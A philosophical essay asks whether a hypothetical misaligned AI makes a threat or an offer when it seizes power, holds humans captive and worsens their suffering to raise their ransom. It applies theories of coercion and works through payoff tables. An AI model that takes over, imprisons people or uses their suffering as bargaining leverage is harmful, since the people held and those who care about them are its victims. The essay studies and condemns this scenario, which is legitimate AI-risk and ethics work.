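# Whether an AI that worsens captive humans' conditions to raise their ransom makes a threat or an offer

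## The case: an AI that holds humans for sale and worsens their conditions

Philosophers who write about coercion usually distinguish threats from offers by asking whether a proposal leaves its recipient worse or better off than they would otherwise have been. Most proposals are easy to sort this way, but writing about the risks of artificial intelligence has produced a hard case. Suppose that a misaligned AI, one whose goals conflict with what its developers intended, takes power from humanity. It keeps some people alive, frozen, or as stored copies of their minds, hoping to sell them to someone who cares about them. Before it names a price, it worsens their conditions, and it then proposes to end their suffering if the buyer pays. This is an improvement for sale when compared with the captives' present state, but it looks like extortion when compared with the state in which the AI could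 have left them, so the verdict depends on which comparison is right.

The AI holds the captives and controls their conditions. The captives have no say in the bargain and nothing to trade. The buyer is any agent that cares about the captives and has something the AI wants, perhaps an alien civilisation or a human civilisation elsewhere that kept control of its own AI.

In a robbery, the gunman threatens the person whose wallet he wants, and nobody doubts that she would have kept it if he had stayed away. The AI's buyer, by contrast, is in no danger. It loses only because it cares what happens to the captives, and if it stopped caring, the AI would have no leverage over it. Kidnapping is a closer comparison, since there too one person suffers and another pays. But a kidnapped child was taken from a home and from parents who already knew her. The AI's buyer may never have heard of the captives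 until they were put up for sale, and the world they might have returned to may no longer exist. If the AI had no interest in selling them, they might simply be dead.

### Why an AI might keep humans to sell them

In *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs seize effectively all power, about half of the people then living die in expectation, and that literal extinction is about 25% likely. He expects that an AI with no reason to keep humans would kill them, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion, by boiling the oceans or taking the Earth apart for material. But a very weak motive to keep them could be enough to save many people, because it would take so few resources. Keeping humans physically alive would probably slow the expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year, which amounts to well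 under a billionth of the resources that the AIs will eventually reach. Keeping them only as uploads (digital emulations of scanned brains) might take closer to a trillionth.

Greenblatt thinks such a motive might arise because the AI cares about humans a little, or because others pay it to keep them. Those others could be aliens whom the AI meets as it spreads, or partners in acausal trade, in which agents who can never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other would do in return. He puts the chance of at least a small motive at perhaps 85%, allows about 20% for the ways in which a small motive could fall short, and arrives at roughly 70%. He gives no separate figure for payment, so the 70% cannot serve as the probability of a sale. His fatality figures also don't show how many captives there would be. He counts as dead anyone whom the AI uploads without consent and who would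 object on reflection, so the deaths could include people held captive as brain scans.

One reader of the post objected that people normally spend nothing on a weak preference. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at five cents does not spend 1% of her money on apples. She buys peaches, and an AI with a faint liking for humans might likewise use every galaxy for something it likes more. Greenblatt answered that by slight caring he meant a willingness to actually give up a billionth or a trillionth of one's resources. Whoever is right, the objection is much weaker against the idea that an AI would keep humans to sell them, because that AI doesn't need to like its captives as long as it expects a price above the cost of keeping them.

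David Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes specific terms for a trade. He imagines a future humanity that has built a superintelligence aligned with its wishes. It runs many simulations of societies on the verge of building advanced AI, convincing enough that a young AI cannot tell them from reality. When a simulated AI takes over and then spares its humans, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that had just taken over our own world would not know whether it was in a simulation, so it would do well to give up one planet for a good chance of ten.

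Matolcsi's payment depends on how the AI treats humans. He would give it ten planets for leaving them nicely alone, with a deduction in proportion to how many it kills while taking power. He would still give two if some human population survived in freedom, and two if the AI killed everyone physically but ran their uploads, provided the uploads had experiences like those of the originals. The AI could earn ten more by improving the Earth.

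Nate Soares, who works on AI risk at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concedes that an AI might scan people's brains before killing them, in case it later met aliens who wanted the scans. He regards this as a narrow possibility, though, and expects most versions of it to involve a step that most people would call death. In the discussion under Matolcsi's post, he doubted that human buyers could afford the purchase. His argument uses the many-worlds reading of quantum mechanics, on which history keeps splitting into branches. If humanity's survival required 75 even-odds quantum events to all go the right way, humanity would survive in only one branch in 2^75 (about 4 × 10^22). Even if the people in that branch gave up their entire universe, they could not buy each doomed branch a single star. Matolcsi thought the world was far more chaotic than that. Soares also considered an insurance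 pool, in which many alien species agree in advance to ransom whichever of them lose control of their AIs, but he thought the premiums would be high and the failures correlated.

While working out the terms of a bet that Matolcsi had proposed, Soares later came to accept that an AI should take the simulators' deal if their simulations are compelling. He still thought the simulations were an unnecessary detour, because aliens could show themselves and buy the humans outright. He therefore reduced the whole argument to "maybe we'll get sold to aliens". He expected many of those buyers to act on a whim, and the future to be more weird than nice.

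*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky, is more dismissive. Under the heading *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, its online resources answer that AI is overwhelmingly more likely to kill everyone. They compare this to warning a friend who is about to drink poison. One would shout "you'll die" even though a brilliant doctor might conceivably save him and leave him paralysed from the neck down. The book's *Resources for Chapter 5* base the pessimism largely on the claims that humans are not the most efficient solution to almost any problem and that an AI is unlikely to care about them even slightly. Both are reasons to doubt that an AI would want humans for itself. They are weaker reasons to doubt that it would keep humans to sell, since a seller need not have a use for what it sells or care about it.

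An AI might hold humans for sale because keeping them would take few resources and someone might buy them. People who make this argument differ widely over how likely that is. Greenblatt calls his notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative.

### From selling captives to degrading them

None of these writers considers an AI that worsens its captives' conditions to raise their price, so that step is a hypothetical extension of their scenario. Greenblatt comes nearest, because his notes list threats among the reasons an AI might do something to humans as bad as killing them. The AI might make the threat itself, or another system might make it and pay the AI to carry it out. He expects that this would probably lead to outcomes worse than death. He thinks active motives to kill humans are unlikely as a group, and he does not say how much of that small probability comes from threats.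 Matolcsi declined to make a blanket commitment to pay, because acausal trade could become frightening if nobody works out how to handle blackmail.

The extension needs only one change to Matolcsi's price list. His buyer pays according to how well the AI has kept its humans, so cruelty lowers the price. In the extension, the buyer pays for a rescue, and the price depends on the gap between the captives' current conditions and their conditions once freed. Cruelty widens that gap and so raises the price. Below, "degradation" means making the captives' conditions worse than they would otherwise have been under the AI, with the aim of widening the gap.

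### Threat, offer and baseline

A threat is a proposal to make the recipient worse off than some baseline unless they comply. For example, a man tells a café owner that he will break her windows unless she pays him £100 a week. The baseline is what she expected, which was that her windows would stay intact, and she will be worse off than that if she refuses.

An offer is a proposal to make the recipient better off than the baseline if they comply. Suppose a glazier proposes to replace a café's cracked window for £100. If the owner refuses, she still has the cracked window, and if she accepts, she gets a sound one, which she may well value at more than £100.

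The baseline is the course of events with which one compares the proposal, and it may not be obvious even when nobody disputes the facts. If a landlord raises the rent from £800 to £900 next year, the tenant is worse off than she is now. But if every similar flat in the street costs £1,000, she is better off than she would be in any of them.

If the glazier had cracked the window himself the night before, he would still say the same words to the café owner about a window in the same state. The AI is in this position once it has worsened its captives' conditions, except that the captives do not belong to the buyer the way the window belongs to the café owner. The AI makes its proposal to the buyer, whose welfare depends on what happens to people it cares about.

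Matolcsi and Soares have already disagreed about a similar case with the roles reversed, in which humans make the proposal and AIs receive it. Matolcsi insists that his scheme does not threaten the AIs, because an AI that refuses to spare its humans still gets a server to run on, and most AIs would be glad that the simulators had created extra copies of them. Soares replied that the scheme does threaten at least one kind of AI, one that cares about the experiences of all its copies, weighted by how many there are, and that a sane AI would ignore the threat. Matolcsi compares the scheme's outcome with a world in which the simulated copies never existed. Soares did not say what he was comparing it with, but it cannot have been that world.

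### The example in numbers

A small example shows the AI's incentive. The values are invented, and the units are arbitrary but can be thought of as planets. The buyer values released captives at 10 and captives stored unharmed at 0. It values deleted captives at -5 and degraded captives at -10, because it considers them better off deleted than left to suffer. The AI uses 1 unit, once, to store the captives and 1 more to degrade them. It has no use for the captives except to sell them.

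The price depends on the fallback, which is what happens to the captives if bargaining ends without a sale. The buyer's gain from a purchase, before it pays, is the value of release minus the value of the fallback. Assume that the two sides split this gain equally:

price = (value of release − value of fallback) / 2

If the captives are in unharmed storage and would stay there without a sale, the buyer's gain is 10 − 0 = 10 and the price is 5. After the storage cost, the AI makes a profit of 4. If the AI has degraded them and would leave them that way without a sale, the buyer's gain is 10 − (−10) = 20 and the price is 10. The AI has spent 2 in total, so its profit is 8.

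| | Unharmed captives | Degraded captives |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer if no sale takes place | 0 | -10 |
| Value to the buyer once released | 10 | 10 |
| Buyer's gain before paying | 10 | 20 |
| Price | 5 | 10 |
| AI's costs | 1 | 2 |
| AI's profit | 4 | 8 |
| Buyer's position after paying | 5 | 0 |

The price doubles because the buyer is now worse off without a deal, even though a deal still gets it the same thing, released captives worth 10 to it. (The example assumes that the suffering has no lasting effect that matters to the buyer. If it did, the released captives would be worth less and the price would rise by less.) Each point by which the AI lowers the buyer's fallback adds half a point to the price, so the AI gains from worsening conditions whenever half of the drop exceeds the cost of causing it. Here half of the drop is 5 and the cost is 1.

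The result depends little on the equal split. If the AI takes a share *s* of the buyer's gain, it makes 10*s* − 1 from unharmed captives and 20*s* − 2 from degraded ones, exactly twice as much. The exact doubling is specific to the chosen numbers, but with these numbers any AI that could profit from selling humans could profit more by hurting them first, provided the buyer keeps paying.

The buyer finishes at 0 instead of 5. Of the 5 it loses, 4 go to the AI as extra profit, and the remaining 1 is the cost of making the captives suffer.

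## The view that it is a threat because the captives are owed better

The AI in the example made its captives suffer so that the buyer would pay 10 instead of 5. On one view, its proposal is a threat simply because it ought not to have done that. The right comparison is with the moral baseline, which is what would happen if the AI did what it ought to do. In that case it would not be hurting anyone, so a buyer who refuses to pay ends up with something worse than the baseline, however long the captives have been suffering and however politely the AI states its terms.

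The idea of a moral baseline comes from the American philosopher Robert Nozick's 1969 article "Coercion". Kiener, in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Coercion*, calls the article the most important modern contribution to the subject.

### Nozick's conditions

Nozick wanted to define coercion, and he considered only coercion by threats, leaving aside direct force such as locking someone up. He began with a definition by the legal theorists Hart and Honoré and repaired it whenever he found a counterexample. The list below follows the reconstruction in a university course handout, *Coercion* (2026), with the AI and the buyer in place of Nozick's P and Q. The AI coerces the buyer into paying if and only if:

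1. the AI threatens to bring about some consequence if the buyer refuses, and knows that it is threatening this;
2. the prospect of that consequence makes refusing a much less attractive choice;
3. part of the AI's reason for settling on the consequence is that it makes refusing worse for the buyer;
4. the buyer does not refuse;
5. part of the buyer's reason for paying is to avoid the consequence, or to make it less likely;
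6. the buyer knows that the AI has threatened it;
7. a buyer who refused and suffered the consequence would be worse off.

The last condition excludes the case of a man who says he will turn off his hearing aid if you speak another word. He gives you a reason to stop talking, but if you carry on, the worst that happens is that he doesn't hear you. The fifth condition excludes the case of a robbery victim who thinks the gun is fake and hands over his money out of pity for the robber.

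The third condition separates threats from warnings. Suppose an employer announces that the business will close if the workers vote for a union. The announcement is a threat if the employer would rather stay open and has decided on closure only to frighten them. If the employer would rather close than deal with a union, and is just informing the workers of this, it is a warning. An AI that hurts its captives to raise their price clearly meets the third condition. An AI that says it will delete unsold captives because storing them costs too much is closer to giving a warning.

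The discussion so far uses the word "threat" without defining it. Almost any proposal can sound like a threat. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives the example of "your money or your life", which could come from a mugger or from a company selling a life-saving drug. Nozick's baseline was the normal or expected course of events. On his test, a proposal is a threat if the alternative the recipient likes less is worse than that baseline. For the mugger's victim, that alternative is keeping her purse and getting hurt.

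### The slave case

"Expected" can mean likely, or it can mean right, as when a teacher expects pupils to be honest. In Nozick's best-known example, what is likely differs from what is right. A slave owner beats his slave every morning, for reasons unrelated to anything the slave does. One day he says that he will not beat the slave tomorrow if and only if the slave now does A.

The slave would rather do A than refuse and be beaten. On the expected baseline, he would have been beaten anyway, so refusing leaves him no worse off and the owner has made an offer. Refusing does leave him worse off than the moral baseline, on which nobody beats him, so by that standard the owner has made a threat. Most people think a slave who does A to escape a beating is giving in to a threat.

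When the two baselines differ, Nozick proposed using "the course of events that the recipient of the action prefers". The slave prefers not to be beaten, so the moral baseline applies and the proposal is a threat. The rule can also select the usual course of events over the moral one. In another of Nozick's examples, an addict's regular dealer says he will now supply the drug only if the addict beats somebody up. Nozick counts this as a threat to withhold the drug, whereas the same proposal from a stranger would be an offer. The addict presumably prefers the usual course of events, in which he buys his drugs, to a morally proper one in which nobody sells him any.

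The slave case also shows what is wrong with relying on the expected baseline alone. The owner's proposal counts as an offer only because he has beaten the slave so regularly. If he had been kind until yesterday, the same words would have been a threat on either baseline. An extortionist could therefore turn a threat into an offer by being cruel for long enough beforehand. An AI could mistreat its captives for a century before it looked for a buyer, and by then anyone would expect them to suffer. Cruelty does not change the moral baseline, however long it lasts. This is the best argument for using that baseline, and it applies to the captives without special assumptions about machines.

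Suppose the AI has kept the captives in misery for a century and will continue unless someone pays. In the example's numbers, a buyer who refuses is at −10. The expected baseline is also −10, so by that baseline the AI is making an offer. But if the AI ought at least not to be hurting the captives, the moral baseline is unharmed storage, at 0. The buyer prefers 0 to −10, so under Nozick's rule the moral baseline applies. Refusal leaves the buyer 10 below it, so the AI is making a threat.

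The AI also proposes to free the captives if the buyer pays, which is better for them than unharmed storage. Philosophers call a proposal like this a "throffer", because one half is better than the baseline and the other half is worse. The analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts throffers as threats, since only the half that the recipient likes less matters. The combination may explain why the AI's proposal can look like both a rescue and extortion. In the example, though, even a buyer who pays ends up no better off than at the baseline.

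### Whose preferences count

In the slave case, the same man receives both the proposal and the beatings. Here, the AI makes its proposal to the buyer but inflicts the suffering on the captives, so it matters whose preferences the rule refers to. Nozick's phrase, "the recipient of the action", seems to refer to the captives. The Stanford Encyclopedia's paraphrase uses the recipient of the proposal instead, which would be the buyer.

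Whose preferences count makes no difference if the buyer wants what the captives want. But Soares expected that aliens might buy humans on a whim, and such a buyer could want something else. An alien collector, for example, might dislike seeing humans suffer but like owning them. If the AI had behaved as it should, humans would be free and he could not buy any, so he prefers the course of events in which they suffer until somebody buys them. If his preferences count, the rule selects the expected baseline and the AI is making him an offer. One proposal can be a threat to one party and an offer to another, so this result isn't absurd. But it means the captives' claim to better treatment counts only when the buyer wants it respected, and nobody who thinks the proposal is a threat *because* the captives are owed better can accept that.

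Relying more heavily on preferences doesn't help either. Michael Gorr argued that if the recipient's preferences decide the cases in which the two baselines diverge, they should decide all the others. But people would like all sorts of things, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out. Customers would like free electricity, so on this view a power company that cuts off people who don't pay would be threatening them. Likewise, every buyer would like to have the captives for nothing, so every seller would be making a threat, however it had treated them.

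### Wertheimer's version

In *Coercion* (1987), the standard work on the subject, Alan Wertheimer held that a proposal is a threat if it would leave the recipient worse off than the recipient ought to be, a test that does not refer to preferences. He thought that the answer usually depends on whether the proposer would be violating the recipient's rights.

Garnett (2018), in *Coercion*, argues for this approach by comparing two pharmacists. One runs her own shop and charges $50 for a medicine that her customer urgently needs, a reasonable price that he can afford. The other is publicly funded and has a duty to dispense the medicine free, but demands a $50 kickback. Both customers must choose between paying $50 and going without, yet only the second could fairly demand his money back on the grounds that the pharmacist had coerced him. The difference is that the second customer already had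 a right to the medicine. The AI resembles the corrupt pharmacist because it charges for relief that it should provide free.

*On the Moral Objection to Coercion* (White, 2017) presents two cases that make it hard to explain the difference between permissible and wrongful threats by the amount of pressure applied. A supervisor may threaten to fire an employee if he doesn't hand in his reports by the end of the day, but she may not threaten to slash his tyres, even though he would much rather lose his tyres than his job. Accounts based on an overpowering effect on the victim's will, such as Harry Frankfurt's, have trouble explaining why the threat he could more easily resist is the one that wrongs him.

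Wertheimer added a second test because a wrongful threat can be trivial. A threat counts as coercion only if it leaves the recipient no reasonable choice but to give in, and he treated that as a moral question too. In Kiener's examples, someone might be entitled to damage a car to save his own arm, but not to kill a person to save his flowers. So a buyer who accepts that the AI is threatening it still doesn't know whether it may pay the ransom, or whether it should.

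### When the victim is a third party

Wertheimer's first test doesn't fit the captives' case as it stands. The test is whether the proposer would violate the *recipient's* rights, and here the recipient is a buyer who may live in another galaxy and have no claim on the AI. Kiener likewise describes moralised views, which include Wertheimer's, as depending on whether the act would wrong "the person addressed". In his main text, Garnett describes the coercer as proposing to violate the rights of the person who must comply, but his more careful definition in a footnote requires only that the coercer propose to violate *someone's* rights.

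Ordinary judgement supports the footnote. In White's example, Gray gets Black to do something by threatening to harm Blue. If she were merely ready to harm Blue, only Blue would have a complaint. Once she uses that readiness to influence Black, it seems clear that she wrongs Black too. Some theories of coercion cannot account for this. Vinit Haksar suggests that a threat is wrong because it shows a readiness to do wrong. White replies that this readiness explains why Blue has a complaint but not why Black does.

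He also examines Japa Pallikkathayil's theory that coercers take away options their victims are entitled to. A mugging victim is entitled to keep both her money and her life. But nobody is entitled to a combination of two things without being entitled to each of them, and White thinks many threats take away combinations that include something the victim is not entitled to. If I threaten to pour beer on your head unless you leave a barstool, I take away the option of sitting there with dry hair. I could have innocently taken away the same option by sitting on the last free stool myself. Similarly, the buyer is entitled to its own resources but perhaps not to the captives' welfare.

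White's own explanation is that a coercer gives the victim a responsibility that the victim should not have to carry. Everyone is responsible for keeping their own conduct permissible. A mugger who says "your wallet, or I shoot that man" announces that she will not take on this responsibility herself, and that whether she commits murder now depends on you. You can't responsibly decide what to do with your wallet without considering the man, and people could reasonably criticise you if you let him die to keep a little cash. The mugger is still to blame if she shoots, but she has made you responsible for preventing it.

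The AI does the same to the buyer. It had a duty not to hurt the captives, and it now makes the buyer pay for it to fulfill that duty. White's account also explains why a messenger who only told the buyer about the captives would not be coercing anyone. The news might influence the buyer's decision just as much, but the messenger would not be refusing a responsibility of its own.

Strictly, this shows only that the AI wrongs the buyer, and White says that his arguments don't rely on any particular way of telling threats from offers. But one can argue that the proposal is a threat without assuming any duty to the buyer. The AI's duty to the captives settles which course of events to compare the proposal with, and the buyer's concern for them makes the difference a loss to the buyer, of 10 in the example. Anderson (2008), in *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer*,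 describes most recent accounts as explaining coercion by changes in the target's own situation. The proposal meets that requirement too, provided that "situation" includes what happens to those whom the target cares about.

### Whether the account goes in a circle

With a moral baseline, we must know what the AI owes its captives before we can say whether its proposal is a threat or an offer. Kiener reports the objection that this makes the concept of coercion redundant or circular and gets the explanation backwards. If the proposal is a threat because the AI is acting wrongly, we can hardly then explain why the AI is acting wrongly by saying that it is making a threat. Critics such as Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, would instead attribute the wrong to a loss of freedom.

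The view is not circular, because the duty doesn't depend on the threat. Making captives suffer for profit is wrong whether or not anyone ever proposes to sell them, so we can establish the duty first and then use it to classify the proposal. Classifying it as a threat matters because it identifies the buyer as a second victim. The view also doesn't require a complete moral theory. Garnett notes that even people who doubt that rights are morally fundamental, such as indirect consequentialists, can use the idea of a rights violation, and hardly any moral outlook permits torture to raise a price.

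The objection has more force when the AI's duty is less obvious. Suppose the AI proposes to delete the captives unless the buyer pays, which would leave a buyer who refused at −5. This is a threat if the AI must keep storing the captives at its own expense, since the moral baseline is then 0, but an offer if it may stop whenever it likes, since the baseline is then −5. Which baseline is right depends on whether deleting a stored mind is killing someone or ceasing to help them, and there may be no agreed answer.

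The course handout suggests keeping a morally neutral baseline and calling proposals like the slave owner's "immoral offers", which is simpler because it avoids the argument about duties. But a private pharmacist who charged a desperate man $5,000 for a cheap drug would also be making an immoral offer, and she would differ from the corrupt pharmacist, who charges for something the customer already has a right to. The AI is doing what the corrupt pharmacist does, and calling its proposal an "immoral offer" obscures that difference.

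### Whether an AI can owe anything

The AI's beliefs about its duties don't affect whether it is making a threat. Many slave owners sincerely believed they were entitled to beat their slaves, but they were still making threats when they warned of a beating. A harder problem for this view is that a misaligned AI may not be able to have duties at all, in which case asking what it ought to do is like asking what a flood ought to do.

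Kiener describes a less demanding moralised view that may help, on which a proposal is illegitimate if the act is of a kind that would normally wrong a person, even if it does not do so in the case at hand. Torture is an act of that kind, whoever or whatever carries it out. One could also define the baseline by what the captives have a claim to, without mentioning the AI's obligations. Some philosophers would answer that the captives cannot have a claim against something that cannot have duties. But an AI that can study what people value and demand something in return for stopping is at least a far better candidate for having duties than a flood.

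Either repair has a drawback. White's explanation requires the coercer to refuse a responsibility, which he attributes to functioning, mature adults. An AI with no responsibilities would therefore not be wronging the buyer in White's sense. We could then claim only that the buyer faces something worse than the captives should have to endure. That weaker claim may still support some of the three conclusions that Garnett says people draw from coercion: the coercer acted wrongly, the victim is not fully to blame for complying, and nobody should hold the victim to a promise made under pressure. If the AI is not responsible, the first conclusion fails. The other two are about the buyer, and it would still seem harsh to condemn a buyer who gave up a planet to end someone's torture.

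### If the AI owes the captives their freedom

Kiener mentions two possible moral baselines for Nozick's slave, one in which his owner doesn't beat him and one in which he isn't a slave at all. Nozick's verdict is the same on both, because a beating is worse than either. For the captives, the choice of baseline matters. An AI that took over the world and locked people up presumably owes them their freedom as well as freedom from pain. If so, it makes a threat even when it sells captives it has never hurt, because they stay imprisoned if the buyer refuses.

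The table shows how far a refusal leaves the buyer below each moral baseline, using the values from the example.

| What the AI owes the captives | Buyer's position at the baseline | After refusing to buy degraded captives (−10) | After refusing to buy unharmed captives (0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not to hurt them | 0 | 10 below: threat | Level: offer |
| Their freedom | 10 | 20 below: threat | 10 below: threat |

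A defender of the account could reply that threats vary in severity. Even on the second row, degradation doubles the shortfall from 10 to 20, so on this account it still makes a bad proposal much worse. The defender could also count the duties separately. An AI that sells unharmed captives has broken its duty to free them, and one that degrades them first has also broken its duty not to hurt them. The defender could then hold the imprisonment fixed and ask only what the degradation adds, which is the comparison in the first row.

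These replies work as moral criticism of the AI, but they give the buyer little guidance. A buyer who pays for unharmed captives ends up at 5, and one who refuses stays at 0. If the buyer had a rule of never paying under threat, and used the second row to define a threat, it would leave captives in storage whom it could have freed at a worthwhile price. To refuse only the proposals that involve degradation, it would need to hold the imprisonment fixed, and the moral baseline gives no reason to hold that wrong fixed but not the degradation.

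Nozick's third condition comes closer to giving a reason. The AI imprisons people to have something to sell, but it hurts them only to make refusing to pay worse. However, that difference is in the AI's motives, and one could state it without knowing what the captives are owed.

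## The view that it is an offer because payment improves the captives' lot

Those who call the proposal an offer think the comparison that counts is between paying and refusing. Suppose the buyer agrees that the AI ought never to have hurt its captives, refuses to give in to a threat, and walks away. The captives go on suffering as before, and the buyer in the example ends up at −10, when paying would have put it at 0. The captives were already suffering before the AI named a price and would have kept suffering if it had said nothing, so on this view the proposal only gave them a way out.

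This view doesn't require a theory of what an AI owes its captives, or of whether an AI can owe anything. It also compares only courses of events that are still possible. The buyer can't change how the AI has already treated the captives, so a buyer who judges the proposal against a past in which the AI behaved well may be putting principle ahead of the captives' welfare. The buyer's attitude also supports the view. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion*, someone who gets an offer probably wants the proposer to make it, while someone who gets a threat wishes that the nasty half of it did not apply. A buyer who already knew about the suffering and could not stop it would be relieved to receive the AI's proposal.

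The case for calling the AI's proposal an offer depends on treating the captives' existing suffering as the baseline. It isn't enough that paying is better than refusing, because that is also true in a robbery, where the victim does better to hand over her wallet than to get shot. Unlike the captives, who were already suffering when the AI made its proposal, she was safe until the robber made his demand.

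### How long before suffering counts as normal

The expected baseline depends on the two sides' past dealings. Rivera (2014), in *Coercion and Captivity*, uses this to explain why Nozick's addict gets a threat from his regular dealer but an offer from a stranger. The addict was counting on the dealer to supply him and had no reason to count on the stranger.

If an AI stores its captives unharmed for years, starts hurting them on Monday and demands a ransom on Tuesday, the normal course of events is surely still that they are unharmed, so the proposal is a threat. If it demands the ransom after hurting them for a century, suffering has become the normal course of events, and the proposal is an offer. The proposal must therefore change from a threat to an offer at some point during that century, although the AI is doing the same thing to the same people for the same reason.

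In *Coercive Wage Offers*, Zimmerman discusses a similar case between two people, taken from the philosopher Daniel Lyons. A man has owed a debt for so long that his creditor has lost hope of being paid. When the creditor pleads one last time, the debtor agrees to pay if the creditor first does a disagreeable job for him. This counts as an offer if the job is less unpleasant than going without the money, but only because the debtor held out until the creditor lost hope. If a more optimistic creditor had still expected the money, the same proposal would have been a threat.

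If the recipient's expectations determine whether the AI is making a threat or an offer, the AI may not need to wait. A civilisation that had met a hundred AIs that hurt their captives would expect the next one to do the same. The first of those AIs would have been making a threat and the hundredth an offer, even though they behaved identically.

The label matters to the AI only if it matters to the buyer. Suppose the buyer refuses all threats, accepts worthwhile offers, and treats suffering as normal once it has lasted a hundred years. The AI then has reason to hurt its captives for a hundred years before it makes contact. It earns 8 from degraded captives and 4 from unharmed ones, so waiting is worthwhile if it costs less than 4. If Greenblatt is right about how few resources it takes to keep humans, it would cost almost nothing. Raising the limit to a thousand years would extend the suffering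 by nine hundred years. The AI would lose its reason to wait only if the buyer never treated suffering as normal, however long it lasted, and that buyer would have given up the expected baseline for these cases. Any limit would also be hard to enforce, because the buyer may first hear of the captives from the AI, which can lie about when the suffering began.

Waiting could do the captives lasting harm. According to Rivera, long imprisonment can wear away a person's ability to make choices, so that some former prisoners try to get back into prison. The example assumed that suffering leaves no lasting effects. Suppose instead that it lowers the value of released captives from 10 to 10 − *d*. The price becomes (20 − *d*)/2, and after costs of 2 the AI's profit is 8 − *d*/2. This stays above 4, the profit from unharmed captives, until *d* reaches 8, so the AI could destroy most of the released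 captives' value and still earn more than if it had not harmed them.

A defender of the expected baseline might exclude any history the AI created for the sake of the sale. That would deal with the case of the patient AI, but the defender would then have to decide which of the AI's own actions to leave out of the comparison.

### Frankfurt's merchant and the subtraction test

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt objected to Nozick's baseline with the case of a butcher who raises the price of sausages. Nobody thinks the butcher is threatening his customers. He is only making them a poorer offer. But they expected to pay the old price and are now worse off than they expected to be, so the expected baseline counts the increase as a threat. The same would be true of an AI that raised its ransom for unharmed captives from 5 to 6 without touching them. The expected baseline therefore misclassifies some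 offers as threats, as well as misclassifying a patient torturer's threats as offers.

According to a 2026 university handout on Frankfurt's views, his alternative is to compare the recipient's situation with what would have happened if the proposer had never intervened. If the butcher had never opened his shop, his customers could not buy his sausages at any price, so a customer who refuses the new price loses nothing. If the robber had never come along, his victim would have kept both her wallet and her life.

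It is obvious what to subtract in the cases of the butcher and the robber. The AI, however, has captured the humans, kept them, hurt them and offered them for sale, and whether it makes a threat or an offer depends on how much of this we subtract. The table assumes that the buyer values humans who were never captured the same as released captives, at 10, and humans killed by some other AI the same as deleted captives, at −5.

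| What we subtract | What happens instead | Buyer's position | After refusing degraded captives (−10) | After refusing unharmed captives (0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the proposal | The captives stay as they are | −10 if degraded, 0 if unharmed | Level: offer | Level: offer |
| The degradation | The captives are in unharmed storage | 0 | 10 below: threat | Level: offer |
| Everything the AI has done | Humans keep control of Earth | 10 | 20 below: threat | 10 below: threat |
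| Everything the AI has done | Another AI takes over and kills everyone | −5 | 5 below: threat | 5 above: offer |

Subtracting only the degradation gives the most useful result for a buyer, because it distinguishes an AI that hurts its captives from one that only sells them. If we subtract everything the AI has done, the verdict on unharmed captives depends on whether humanity would have survived without this AI, which the buyer may be unable to find out. The verdict on degraded captives is the same under both methods, because the AI has left them worse off than if they were free or dead.

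The sale of the captives counts as an offer only if we imagine away the AI's message but keep everything the AI did to make the message effective. It is hard to justify calling that a situation in which the AI never intervened. Imagining that the glazier cracked the café's window and then stayed at home would not remove his intervention. So by Frankfurt's test, the merchant makes an offer and the AI makes a threat. Like the moral baseline, though, the test gives no reason to remove the worsened conditions but keep the imprisonment.

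Zimmerman raises a related problem about whether to subtract a single action or every action of its type. In a perfectly competitive labour market, removing one employer's wage offer changes nothing, since the worker would get the same offer from another employer. Removing all such offers might leave the worker in a quite different economy. When Nozick considered punishment, he preferred to subtract only the single act, because nobody knows what the world would be like if no crime were ever punished. Zimmerman replies that if we do know what the world would be like without a whole type of action, we can subtract the type. The last two rows of the table could differ in this way. If we remove one AI, another may take its place, but if we remove every AI that would seize power, humans keep the planet.

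Frankfurt also thought that refusing someone a benefit can be a threat if the proposer has the recipient "in his power". On the handout's account, this requires that the recipient can't readily get the benefit elsewhere, that he needs it to avoid a serious decline in his welfare, and that the proposer asks an improper price. In Frankfurt's example, a mugger lacks this power over a victim who owns seven-league boots and can be miles away in a single step. The buyer's ability to stop caring about the AI's captives doesn't seem to be a similar escape, because Frankfurt's point was that a penalty doesn't count if it is *reasonable* to be indifferent to it, and it is hardly reasonable to be indifferent to torture.

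The improper price causes more trouble, because calling 10 an improper price for ending suffering that the seller caused requires a moral judgement, which people who call the proposal an offer had hoped to avoid. Zimmerman also doubts that a threat has to involve anything improper. He borrows another case from Lyons, in which a donor threatens to stop funding a college unless it admits more women. The donor never had to give the money and is asking for something just, but he is still making a threat.

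### Offers that coerce

Zimmerman keeps the normal course of events as the baseline, so he accepts that Nozick's slave owner is making an offer. But he argues that an offer can coerce, and that this one does because the slave would much rather be free before the offer is made, and the owner is preventing that.

For Zimmerman, an offer is coercive if the recipient would strongly prefer a different, feasible starting point and the proposer actively prevents the recipient from having it. The alternative must be feasible because almost everyone would prefer to start from somewhere better. The prevention condition separates coercion from exploitation. Zimmerman imagines a man who kidnaps a worker from the mainland, leaves him on an island beach, and returns the next day to offer him a miserable job in his factory. The owner of the island's only other factory sees the worker's situation, gets there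 first, and offers him an equally miserable job. Both owners exploit the worker, but only the kidnapper coerces him, because he was the one who put him on the beach.

The captives' case meets all these conditions. The buyer would rather buy the harmed captives than leave them suffering, but would much prefer that the AI had not harmed them. Keeping them unharmed is plainly feasible, since the AI need only stop hurting them, and only the AI prevents it. Its proposal is therefore a coercive offer. This classification recognizes that payment now improves the captives' lot without giving the AI credit for the improvement.

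It also removes the difficulty about time. Whether the captives have suffered for a day or a century, the AI is still keeping them from something better, just as the debtor is still keeping his creditor's money. The AI need not even have started the suffering. Zimmerman thinks a slave owner coerces his slave if he prevents him from freeing himself, even if someone else enslaved him. An AI that took over the captives from another AI and went on hurting them would be in the same position. If instead it found them with a painful illness and demanded payment for a cure, it would be more like the second factory owner.

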